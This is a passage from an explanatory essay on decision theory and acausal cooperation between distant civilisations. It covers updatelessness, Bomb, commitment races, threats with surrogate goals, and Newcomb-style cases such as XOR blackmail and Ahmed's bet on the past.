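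But suppose that N copies of the agent, scattered through the universe, have put the same question to their own calculators. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings, and all those whose calculators reported "true" get the same offer and make the same choice. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and by betting they win $0.99N in total. If X is false, there are only 0.01N, and they lose $10N. An EDT agent that has already raised its confidence in X to 99 per cent calculates:

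**0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = about $0.88N**

The agent therefore takes the bet and in general behaves as though it were 99.99 per cent sure of X. Before anyone used a calculator, the same policy had an expected value of ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N, or about −$4.5N.

The agent has used the calculator's reliability twice, first to raise its confidence in X and then to work out how many copies are betting with it. EDT requires the second step, because the agent's choice is evidence about all those copies, so Christiano drops the first. If the agent keeps its original 50 per cent confidence in X and counts the copies, it accepts odds of up to 99 to 1, which is the sensible answer. On this view, a correct evidential calculation already includes updating, so the agent should not also update beforehand.

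The argument assumes a universe large enough to contain many copies and an agent who cares about all of them equally. It also depends on which copies the choice is evidence about. If the copies whose calculators reported "false" all bet against X on the same terms, the number of bets no longer depends on whether X is true, and the double counting disappears. Without such a special arrangement, double counting seems hard to avoid. FDT would have the same problem if it updated, since it also attributes many agents' actions to one decision.

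An agent can make bad bets if it also treats its own existence as evidence for possibilities that contain more copies of it. In a related example, the agent can pay $10 for a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 for charity. If it wins, it plans to make 1,000 copies of itself, all in its current state of mind. The agent weights each outcome by the number of copies, so winning counts for 0.01 × 1,001 and losing for 0.99 × 1, and it puts its chance of having won at about 91 per cent. It therefore values the ticket at about $91 and would buy it, although the ticket brings in only $1 on average.

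Learning by proof can cause similar trouble. Suppose two independent statements each have an even chance of being true, and let X be the claim that both are true. Half of an agent's copies try to prove the first statement and half try to prove the second, and they succeed whenever their statement is true. An agent that proves its statement should think X has an even chance of being true. But twice as many copies are in its position if X is true as if only one statement is, so an evidential agent bets as though X were twice as likely to be true as false.

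A 2026 reply to Christiano turns this into a guaranteed loss. Before attempting the proof, the agent accepts a bet that loses $1 if X is true and pays $1.10 if the agent's own statement is true but X is false. After a successful proof, it accepts another that pays $0.70 if X is true and loses $1.20 if X is false. Each bet looks favourable when the agent accepts it, but whenever the proof succeeds, the two together lose $0.30 if X is true and $0.10 if X is false. According to the reply, the case against updating on proofs is still weaker than the case against updating on observations. The lottery example does not seem to carry over to proofs, and situations like this one are rarer than unreliable evidence like the calculator's.

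The evidential argument for cooperating with distant aliens rests on the same assumptions: a huge universe, many agents whose choices are correlated with ours, and values that add up over all of them. Anyone who accepts it therefore has a reason to evaluate policies using prior probabilities, even if they find counterfactual mugging unconvincing.

### How far back to stand

An updateless agent judges policies from an earlier standpoint, and what it does depends on which standpoint it picks. In the one-winner example, the natural choice is just before the draw. But a civilisation has already learned a great deal before any such draw, including what its own values are.

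That knowledge affects the case for cooperation. Our values are some evidence about which values are common, since we are one example of a civilisation. Suppose this leads us to think that 80 per cent of civilisations share our values. In the earlier model of two types, where civilisations all commit or all refuse, the average commitment is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2, by our values, so we should refuse. If we set aside that evidence and assume the two types are equally common, the average is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1, or 1, and we should commit.

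This question came up in 2026 in the comments on Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. One reader persuaded Schmied that ECL does not need updatelessness, only an account on which our choice is evidence about similar agents. Another replied that updatelessness could still change whom we should serve under ECL. If we set aside enough of what we have learned, we would have no particular reason to think that our values are common, or that agents who reason like us tend to share them, so we might give other values more weight. The second reader thought the double-counting problem made the case for doing this fairly strong.

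Schmied agreed that this could change the implications but thought the proposal was inconsistent. Our belief that the universe is large rests on what physicists have observed. If we forget everything we have learned, we forget those observations too, and we lose our reason to think there are distant agents to cooperate with. If we forget our values but keep the physicists' findings, we are being updateless selectively. Schmied would prefer to ask directly which possibilities exist or matter, but remained unsure of the answer.

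Schmied is right that an agent cannot reach a useful standpoint just by discarding evidence. Without evidence, it would need a prior over kinds of universe, and the result would depend on that prior. But even without observations, a prior could give substantial weight to large universes, where our choices are evidence about the most agents. The reader's conclusion might therefore still hold, though with much less certainty about which values to serve.

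If an agent chooses a policy as though it did not yet know its own values, it is unclear whose values the policy should promote. The reader's argument requires only that the agent forget how common its values are, and it could still promote them after doing so. If it also forgot which values it had, it would have to weigh everyone's, like the people behind the "veil of ignorance" in political philosophy, who choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it. That requires much more than a bargain between parties who each know what they want.

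Mathematical knowledge raises a different difficulty. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the question of whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that has calculated the digit can try to evaluate its policy as if it hadn't yet done so, but it then has to consider a possibility it can now prove contradictory. The agent can coherently imagine that a coin fell the other way, but nobody has a general method for imagining a different digit while keeping the rest of mathematics intact, including the agent's own reasoning about the digit. Any civilisation that calculates what aliens would do and then tries to choose as if it hadn't faces the same problem.

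### The bomb in the box

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which following the earlier policy seems absurd. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the person would take the right one. It would not have put the bomb there if it had predicted that the person would take the left box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

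CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. FDT agents take the left box. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carried only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box almost certainly meant paying $100. The first policy is better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the person can see the bomb, and appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

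A UDT civilisation that wins the draw also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because it helps despite knowing that helping will bring −1 and refusing 0. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore reject UDT's advice here too. The stakes make Bomb more shocking, but the principle applies whatever the stakes. Defenders of updatelessness reply that we should judge a policy by its results across all the situations it covers, and that a person who would take the left box would almost never see a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same of the transparent boxes, where agents who would take both usually find one of them empty.

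Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice "insane" even in an ordinary case of blackmail. Someone can escape ruin with a single payment of $1, and FDT tells them to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this person has already been threatened, and refusing cannot change that. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

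Asking which agents do best doesn't settle the matter either. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over a whole lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz thinks the lifetime comparison is reasonable, but says FDT can do badly on it too. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing even if he is miserable, so FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent would be.

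Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A CDT prisoner who cared as much about a twin's sentence as about their own would stay silent, and a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer. A CDT civilisation that valued what distant aliens value would help them before or after any draw. Giving a successor these values would be a practical way to make it helpful, but a CDT civilisation that doesn't already have them would have no reason to build such a successor, since it would expect only a loss from doing so.

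### Loyalty to a commitment

Schmied tries to keep the updateless advice without calling it rational to burn to death. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. Everyone can agree that binding oneself to take the left box would have been good before the prediction, provided one thought the cleaning worse than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death. Schmied suggests that the person in the room then takes the left box out of loyalty to a general commitment made earlier. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which is about how we should bind our later selves to choices that may be irrational when the time comes.

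Schmied compares this to resolving to get up early, where the resolution itself can get a person out of bed. Whether anybody could keep such a resolution when facing a live bomb is an open psychological question. A civilisation could avoid the question by building the resolution into its successors, and keeping it would only require giving up a unit of value.

The proposal narrows the disagreement in Bomb, because MacAskill and Schwarz can accept that the early commitment was good and still deny that keeping it is rational. But a reader objected that it gives up the word "rational" too soon, since there might be a simpler theory on which an agent need only do what is rational at every moment. The proposal also doesn't determine how early a standpoint the agent should judge commitments from. If an agent is loyal only to commitments that a past self actually made, a civilisation that has always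 known its own values has no more ignorant self to be loyal to. Schmied's commitment instead covers whatever it would have been good to commit to, so the agent still has to choose a standpoint from which to judge what would have been good. Schmied thinks the reframing ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions about what is real, and considers the original FDT view closer to the truth.

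### Would functional decision theorists cooperate with each other?

Even someone who accepts FDT's advice in Bomb may doubt that FDT supports cooperation with aliens. FDT counts only agents whose choices depend on the same function as ours. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what depends on a function, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Part of the difficulty is that a function that gives one output cannot mathematically give another. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a contradiction, so supposing a different output could imply that the box is full, empty, or contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, so they regard the problem as technical.

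MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when, and only when, ours does not. It computes the same thing as ours if its makers use the sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if they use it as we do. Nothing in the machine itself determines which description is correct. We would have even less idea how to match the inputs and outputs of alien minds to ours.

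Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that even two agents who both accept FDT can end up defecting against each other. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so each can only approximate the ideal theory, and they will probably do so in different ways. Each agent then controls the output of its own approximation. When it considers choosing differently, it holds the other's output fixed, so defecting looks better whatever the other does.

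Kollin prefers updateless EDT. Two approximations of the same ideal are likely to agree, so each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and that may be enough for both to cooperate. A defender of FDT could answer that the two agents might be running exactly the same approximation. In our original two-civilisation example, an agent gains 3 from the other side's commitment and loses 1 by making its own, so an FDT agent would need to think this more than one-third likely before it committed. Kollin thinks the probability would be far too low, since there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and FDT would treat the two choices as independent if the approximations differed even slightly.

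Another possible answer is that each agent could act as though it partly controlled the other, because both know that their approximations derive from the ideal theory. Kollin finds this plausible on its face but does not know how to make it precise.

The updateless evidential agent's advantage also depends on how its reasoning developed. If two AI systems start from different principles and only gradually come closer to an ideal theory, their choices may be much less correlated than those of two systems that approximate the theory directly. Kollin accepts that even the evidential agents might not cooperate then.

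## Commitments that distant agents predict

Aliens who reason nothing like us could still respond to our commitment if they could predict it. In 2022, Paul Christiano called this reciprocity and distinguished it from correlation, where our choice is evidence about theirs because we reason alike. In reciprocity, our choice is evidence about what they predicted we would do, and they act on that prediction.

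In Christiano's example, two civilisations glimpse each other through a wormhole, and each sends one person to play a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates runs a 1 per cent risk of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2 per cent risk. Let K be how much a player values the other's survival compared with their own. Let C be how much their cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates because the two are similar, and let R be how much it raises that probability through the other's prediction. For an evidential player, cooperating is better when

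**K + C + R > ½**

A weak correlation and an unreliable prediction can therefore be enough together when neither would be enough alone.

Acausal trade does not require the parties to be similar, so reciprocity could extend to many more kinds of mind. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* contrasts it with an earlier theory by Gary Drescher that requires similarity, and adds that neither party has to know that the other exists.

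### A gift that depends on a prediction

Suppose a distant civilisation can benefit our values by 3 units. It will do so if it predicts that we will give up 1 unit to benefit its values after working out that it helped us. We never receive a message from the civilisation, so we can only work out whether it helped by modelling it. Its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever policy we follow.

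**We pay if they gave:** 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8

**We refuse:** 0.1 × 3 = 0.3

A CDT agent refuses at every stage. Before working anything out, it assigns a fixed probability q to the gift, so it values paying at 2q and refusing at 3q. After working out that the aliens gave, it values paying at 2 and refusing at 3. It would have a reason to pay only if it thought it might be the aliens' simulation of itself.

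An updateful EDT agent that does not yet know what the aliens did expects 1.8 if it commits to paying and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it commits. If it learns by calculation that the aliens gave before it has committed, it is certain to receive the 3, so it keeps its unit. The aliens can usually foresee this, so an EDT agent that works out what they did before committing expects only 0.3. A UDT agent pays whether or not it has worked this out, because it still compares 1.8 with 0.3.

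*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes one way for an EDT agent to commit in a similar case. Before seeing what the boxes contain, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow, which it gets back only if it leaves the $1,000 behind. Likewise, a civilisation that would forfeit more than 1 unit by refusing would give up 1 unit even after it knew about the gift.

Under EDT, the deadline for committing depends on what the agent knows, so a late commitment can still help. The aliens may have made their prediction a billion years ago, but a commitment today is still evidence about what they predicted. Committing can be the better choice even when the agent has some evidence about the gift. Suppose a rough calculation that is right 90 per cent of the time indicates that the aliens gave. The probability that they gave is then about 0.99 if we commit to paying and 0.5 if we refuse. Committing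 is worth about 1.98 and refusing 1.5, so EDT still recommends committing. Refusing becomes better once the calculation is more than about 95 per cent reliable. An agent that has worked out whether one civilisation gave can still commit to paying others it has not yet studied.

### How well each side must model the other

If the aliens' accuracy is a, paying is worth 2a and refusing is worth 3(1 − a), so paying is better only when a is above 0.6. That is not much better than guessing, but the aliens would have to achieve it without ever observing us, by inferring which civilisations like ours probably exist and how those civilisations would choose.

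Distant agents might predict our commitments by running simulations. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* links simulations to such trade in its title, though one reader thought the title too confident because high transaction costs, for example, could prevent the trade. Christiano expects reciprocity on its own to provide little motive unless both sides are extremely good at reasoning about each other, which we are not. Commitments could make this reasoning easier, since a successor built to follow a simple rule should be easier to predict than a population that may change its mind.

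We also need a model of the aliens. If we gave to them whether or not they gave in return, aliens who knew this would have no reason to give.

Christiano also suggests that poor predictors might be enough if similarity helps them. Suppose the aliens cannot distinguish us from 999 other civilisations, but know roughly what fraction of the thousand would pay, and give to each with that probability. If we alone switched from refusing to paying, the probability would rise by 0.001, which is worth only 0.003 units to us. But if our paying is evidence that 100 of the thousand switch, all thousand receive gifts 10 percentage points more often. Together they gain 300 units and pay at most 100.

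As with correlation alone, this is a bad trade by our values if the agents that switch are mostly ones that share our values. Christiano therefore thinks the argument is much stronger for agents with impartial values than for selfish ones, and calls the whole analysis very rough.

### Models that contain each other

Mutual prediction can lead to a regress. If each side fully simulated the other, every simulation would contain another, without end. Research on program equilibrium offers ways to avoid this. In a program game, each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other program's code before choosing.

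The oldest cooperative solution to the prisoner's dilemma in this setting, which McAfee published in 1984, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. It only compares two texts, so no regress arises. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) calls this solution brittle, because both players must submit exactly the same program. Aliens would be very unlikely to write the same program as us.

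*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, a proof of mutual cooperation would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof of mutual cooperation exists, and both programs cooperate.

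Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain stops after about 20 levels on average. It always stops at a program that cooperates, and every level above copies that move. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time.

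These programs also cooperate with the proof-based ones, so the two sides don't have to use the same method. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites experiments by Hutter in which machine learning methods designed to shape the opponent's learning also reached mutual cooperation, using programs with the structure Oesterheld proposed.

The regress therefore does not rule out mutual prediction in principle. But these programs can all read each other's code, while distant agents would have to guess it.

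### Choosing the same terms

Even perfect prediction would leave the terms of trade open. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved "folk theorems" for program games, showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose each unit that one civilisation gives up is worth 3 units to the other. If both give 1 unit, both gain 2. If the aliens give 1 unit and we give half a unit, we gain 2.5 and they gain 0.5. If we give 1 unit and they give half a unit, the gains are reversed.

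Each side can insist on the terms that favour it or be flexible. A flexible side accepts the terms the other insists on, and two flexible sides settle on equal amounts. If both insist, no trade takes place. The table below shows our gains, and the aliens' gains are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | They are flexible | They insist |
|---|---|---|
| **We are flexible** | 2 | 0.5 |
| **We insist** | 2.5 | 0 |

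This has the structure of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The Nash bargaining solution would select equal amounts here, but the aliens might prefer another solution. Even parties who can make binding joint commitments can fail to agree on a deal because they disagree about what would happen without one, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

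### The race to commit first

If the aliens work out that we have committed to insisting, their best response is to be flexible. We then get 2.5 and they get 0.5, although they did more thinking. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences therefore have a motive to commit as early as possible. "Early" here means before learning about the other's commitments, whatever the clock time, so civilisations that never exchange a signal can still be in a race.

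Each side gains by committing before it has modelled the other, and perhaps before it has thought much about game theory, since even that may reveal what the other will do. If both commit to insisting, both get nothing. The result could be worse if the commitments include punishments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later they are locked into war.

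Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents might not foresee this in time to commit to something better. They do have a motive to learn more first, but the competing motive leads them to commit sooner than would be good for them collectively, when they may not yet be wise enough to see the danger. Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and is not certain that the problem is big.

Agents who are correlated but do not predict each other have no such race, because neither responds to the other's commitment. Correlation can also weaken the motive to insist. For example, if we think the aliens insist with probability 0.6 when we insist and 0.1 when we are flexible, insisting is worth 1 and being flexible is worth 1.85.

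### Threats

Aliens who can predict us can make threats as well as offers. Suppose a civilisation wants 1 unit from us and could do something worth −5 by our values, such as creating many suffering minds. It first predicts, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether we would give in, and commits to the threat only if it expects us to. Later it works out exactly whether we gave in, and carries out any threat it made if we did not.

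A policy of giving in has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and a policy of refusing has one of 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. A UDT agent therefore refuses, even after working out that the aliens have made the threat. An EDT agent would also commit to refusing if it thought of doing so before learning of the threat. If it learns of the threat before committing, it gives in, because giving in is evidence that the aliens will conclude that it gave in, and losing 1 is better than losing 5.

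A CDT agent gives in to a blackmailer on Earth, because doing so keeps the blackmailer quiet, but it never gives in to a distant one, because doing so cannot causally affect what the aliens conclude. Ignoring acausal influence therefore protects it from the threat, but also means it misses out on the gift.

| | Response to a gift | Expected value | Response to a threat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
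| **CDT** | Keeps its unit | 0.3 | Refuses | −0.5 |
| **EDT without an earlier commitment** | Keeps its unit | 0.3 | Pays | −0.9 |
| **UDT** | Pays | 1.8 | Refuses | −0.5 |

UDT does not always recommend refusing. If the threatened harm were 20 instead of 5, refusing would have an expected value of −2, and giving in would be the better policy. At 90 per cent accuracy, refusing is better only if the harm is less than nine times the payment. At 99 per cent accuracy, the limit rises to 99 times the payment, because the aliens are less likely to threaten a refuser by mistake.

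These figures assume that the aliens predict our response before they commit to the threat. In a commitment race, they might commit without predicting whether we would give in, and refusing would then lose us the full 5.

### Ways to avoid or soften a clash

Conditional commitments remove some of the danger. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of committing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other side has made the same commitment. An agent can do this early without being exploited, but it still has to choose the terms of its commitments. In another of the agenda's examples, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Neither can verify the other's commitment until later, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers what the other has done.

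An agent can also make aggressive demands unprofitable. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested that if one driver has committed never to swerve, the other could go straight often enough to make the first regret the commitment. Similarly, if half the resource is a fair share, an agent could accept a demand for 60 per cent with a probability just under five sixths. The demand would then yield slightly less than 50 per cent on average.

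This deters anyone who knows about the policy when choosing what to demand. The agenda's author replies that the other side may have committed earlier, when it expected a softer response. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also argues that very capable agents can still end up in conflict. Afterwards, every party can see an outcome that would have been better for all of them, but risking conflict may have been each one's best choice given what it knew beforehand.

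#### Making conflict less harmful

Other proposals accept that commitments will sometimes clash and try to limit the damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016. An agent adopts an additional goal that doesn't matter by its original values, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what it originally cared about. For instance, we might treat a certain moon being painted green as a loss of 5. If painting the moon is also easier for the aliens than creating suffering minds, they will prefer to threaten to paint it. They are as likely to get their unit as before, but if we refuse, they paint the moon instead of creating suffering minds.

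A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) shows how renegotiation between programs can achieve something similar. Each program computes the outcome of everyone's original strategies. If all the programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies.

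In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach, the players commit to real actions that depend on the result of a substitute game, then play that game with tokens. The substitute preserves the strategic structure of the original, so the players should expect to play it in the same way, but its outcomes are better for everyone. In randomly generated games, this approach made such improvements possible much more often than earlier ones did.

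If these methods make conflict less harmful, agents may demand more, and others who expect this may refuse to take part. The agenda also notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, which is another reason to commit early. Distant aliens would also have to predict our surrogate goal before they could redirect their threats towards it.

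*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the proposal. The author now claims only that it might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

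#### Why updatelessness is not enough

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues against the view that advanced agents will avoid these problems by being updateless. An updateless agent relies on its prior, which may be wrong about other agents. In the table of terms, suppose each side thinks the other is more likely to be flexible than to insist, and sees no correlation between their choices. Insisting then has the higher expected value for both, so both insist and get nothing. Either could have avoided this by first working out what the other would do, but an agent that adapts to what it finds gives the other side a reason to insist.

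Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to fear information. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may clash. An agent also can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

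Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a system becomes more capable, it can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain an advantage over one another.

Another reader proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores its observations when it evaluates policies but still considers its calculations, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that other agents might not adopt the same rule and might exploit those that did. The compromise would also give up much of the gain from trading with distant aliens, because we can learn what they do only by calculation. In the 90 per cent example, such an agent would work out that the aliens gave and, unless it had committed beforehand, would then keep its unit, as an EDT agent does.

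## Is correlation without causation a reason to act?

In the two-civilisation example, our commitment is evidence that raises the probability of theirs from 0.1 to 0.6. EDT counts that difference as a reason to commit, and CDT ignores it because our commitment does not cause theirs. Philosophers have mostly debated this disagreement using cases that don't involve aliens. In some, an EDT agent gives up a real benefit to receive better news, and in others, a CDT agent takes a loss it could foresee.

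### Newcomb's problem and managing the news

The causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and a choice should depend only on the difference it makes. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, EDT still values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it recommends taking one box. Lewis called this advice managing the news and said it "commends the ostrich as rational".

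Evidential decision theorists reject the second premise. Carlsmith suggests imagining practice rounds with toy money. The player hesitates, changes plans at the last moment or chooses with eyes closed, but the box is always full when the player takes it alone and empty when the player takes both. After enough rounds, the player would feel able to decide what the box contains. Carlsmith admits that the case for taking both boxes feels stronger if the predictor was a long-dead great-grandfather who was right 80 per cent of the time and left the boxes in an attic. Our position with distant aliens is more like this second case, because we get no practice rounds and nobody has compared a civilisation's choice with those of its distant counterparts.

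Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's charge against EDT but think Newcomb's problem cannot prove it, because FDT also takes one box, and does so for a reason unrelated to news. In their alternative case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds John sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

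If John does not pay, seeing a red light leaves him 90 per cent confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he may have rigged the light himself, so red is weaker evidence of torture. In a version of the case that avoids disputes about how to reason about one's place in time, his probability of torture falls to about 86.7 per cent, so EDT recommends paying. But the kidnappers torture people who pay as often as people who don't. The probability falls only because paying produces more red lights.

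I think this is a defect in EDT, but it does not count directly against commitments to aliens. If the probabilities in our example are right, civilisations that commit receive help more often than those that refuse. An updateless evidential agent would not pay in John's position either, because before any light flashes, a policy of paying leaves the probability of torture at one half.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

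Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a fatal lesion causes people to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that someone who would enjoy smoking should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. A critic of ECL could say that making a commitment in order to influence distant aliens is the same mistake.

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the standard reply, known as the tickle defence. The lesion presumably works by making people want to smoke. Suppose 80 per cent of people who feel this urge have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Someone who notices the urge already has an 80 per cent probability of having the lesion, and choosing to smoke doesn't change it, so EDT permits them to smoke.

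This defence works only if agents notice whatever is influencing them. An agent that acts on its desires without knowing what they are may still abstain for a bad reason. Christiano accepts this result, arguing that any decision procedure can go wrong when it lacks a critical fact. The defence may also apply to too many cases. Eells thought it covered Newcomb's problem as well, so that EDT would take both boxes. If EDT always recommended the same choice as CDT, it would offer no support for ECL.

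The defence removes only some of our correlations with distant aliens. Suppose part of the correlation comes from evolution tending to make intelligent species generous. Once we know how generous we are, committing tells us nothing more about that tendency. If this knowledge reduced the difference our commitment makes from 0.5 to 0.2, we would give up 1 for an expected gain of 0.6, so EDT would recommend against committing. Correlation that comes from the reasoning itself is harder to remove, because we usually do not know what an argument will lead us to conclude until we have worked through it.

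### XOR blackmail

The tickle defence does not help EDT in XOR blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Termites would cost a homeowner $1 million. An accurate predictor finds out whether the house has them, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, the house has no termites if the homeowner pays, and has them if the homeowner refuses. EDT recommends paying, since it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1 million, and it does so even if the homeowner has perfect self-knowledge.

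Suppose 1 per cent of houses have termites in any year and the predictor repeats this every year without error.

| | Letter arrives | Average payment | Average termite damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays on receiving it** | 99% of years | $990 | $10,000 |
| **Refuses** | 1% of years | $0 | $10,000 |

The homeowner who pays has termites just as often as one who refuses, and loses an extra $990 a year. CDT, FDT and UDT all recommend refusing. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, considers this the most troubling case for EDT.

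Carlsmith contrasts XOR blackmail with a predictor who writes to everyone once a year, having already put termites in the houses of those who would refuse to pay. Here the payers have no termites, and CDT agents get them every year. If the correlation is genuine, a commitment to aliens is more like paying this second predictor, because agents who commit tend to get more help from aliens. EDT fails in XOR blackmail because it takes the letter's arrival as given, even though that depends on how the homeowner would respond. An updateless agent compares the two rows of the table and refuses. XOR blackmail is therefore a reason to be updateless, but it doesn't settle whether correlation is a reason to act.

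### Deterministic twins

Carlsmith's main argument against CDT is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which two copies of a deterministic AI system are far apart but receive exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Since the copies must choose alike, either both get $1 million or both get $1,000. Carlsmith also assumes that an agent should choose between the possible results.

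Whatever the system writes on its whiteboard also appears on its copy's, even if the copy is light-years away. If the system begins 1 per cent confident that the copy will send the money, CDT gives an expected value of $11,000 for taking the $1,000 and $10,000 for sending the million. But because the copy makes the same choice, sending guarantees the system $1 million and taking guarantees it $1,000.

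A causal decision theorist will reject the premise that only the possible results matter, because evaluating an act we don't choose always means supposing something that never happens. On this view, the system should hold its copy's choice fixed when it evaluates such acts, since it has no influence over that choice.

### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed's bet on the past makes this reply harder to accept. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes a version in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that the agent will not raise an arm now. The agent must take one of two bets, one by raising the arm and the other by keeping it down.

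| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise the arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep it down** | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot affect yesterday, so CDT gives P the same probability p for both acts. The expected payoff in dollars is 11p − 1 for raising the arm and 11p − 10 for keeping it down, so CDT recommends raising it, which is better by $9 whatever p is. But P is false if the agent raises the arm and true if the agent keeps it down, so the agent is certain to lose $1 by raising it and certain to win $1 by keeping it down.

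The table for the two civilisations has the same form, since one act is better in both columns and neither act influences which column is actual. Anyone who keeps the arm down has accepted that this kind of dominance argument can fail even when the act has no such influence. But the correlation in the bet is perfect, so they could still deny that a weak correlation is a reason to act.

#### Causalist replies

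James Joyce replies that an agent whose act is already determined has no real decision to make, so the agent should consider only the possibility that its act is undetermined, and therefore raise the arm. Kment objects with another pair of bets. The first pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second costs $1 million if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. Joyce's reasoning seems to favour the second bet even for someone nearly certain of determinism.

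Other causal decision theorists try to avoid the loss. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, set aside outcomes that the agent is sure would break the laws of nature. Raising the arm and winning is one of these, so the agent keeps the arm down. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, proposes an account on which a different choice would have required neither a breach of the laws nor a different beginning of the universe. Even if these proposals succeed, they give us no reason to help aliens. Our committing while they refuse would break no law of nature, so that outcome stays in the calculation and committing remains worse by 1.

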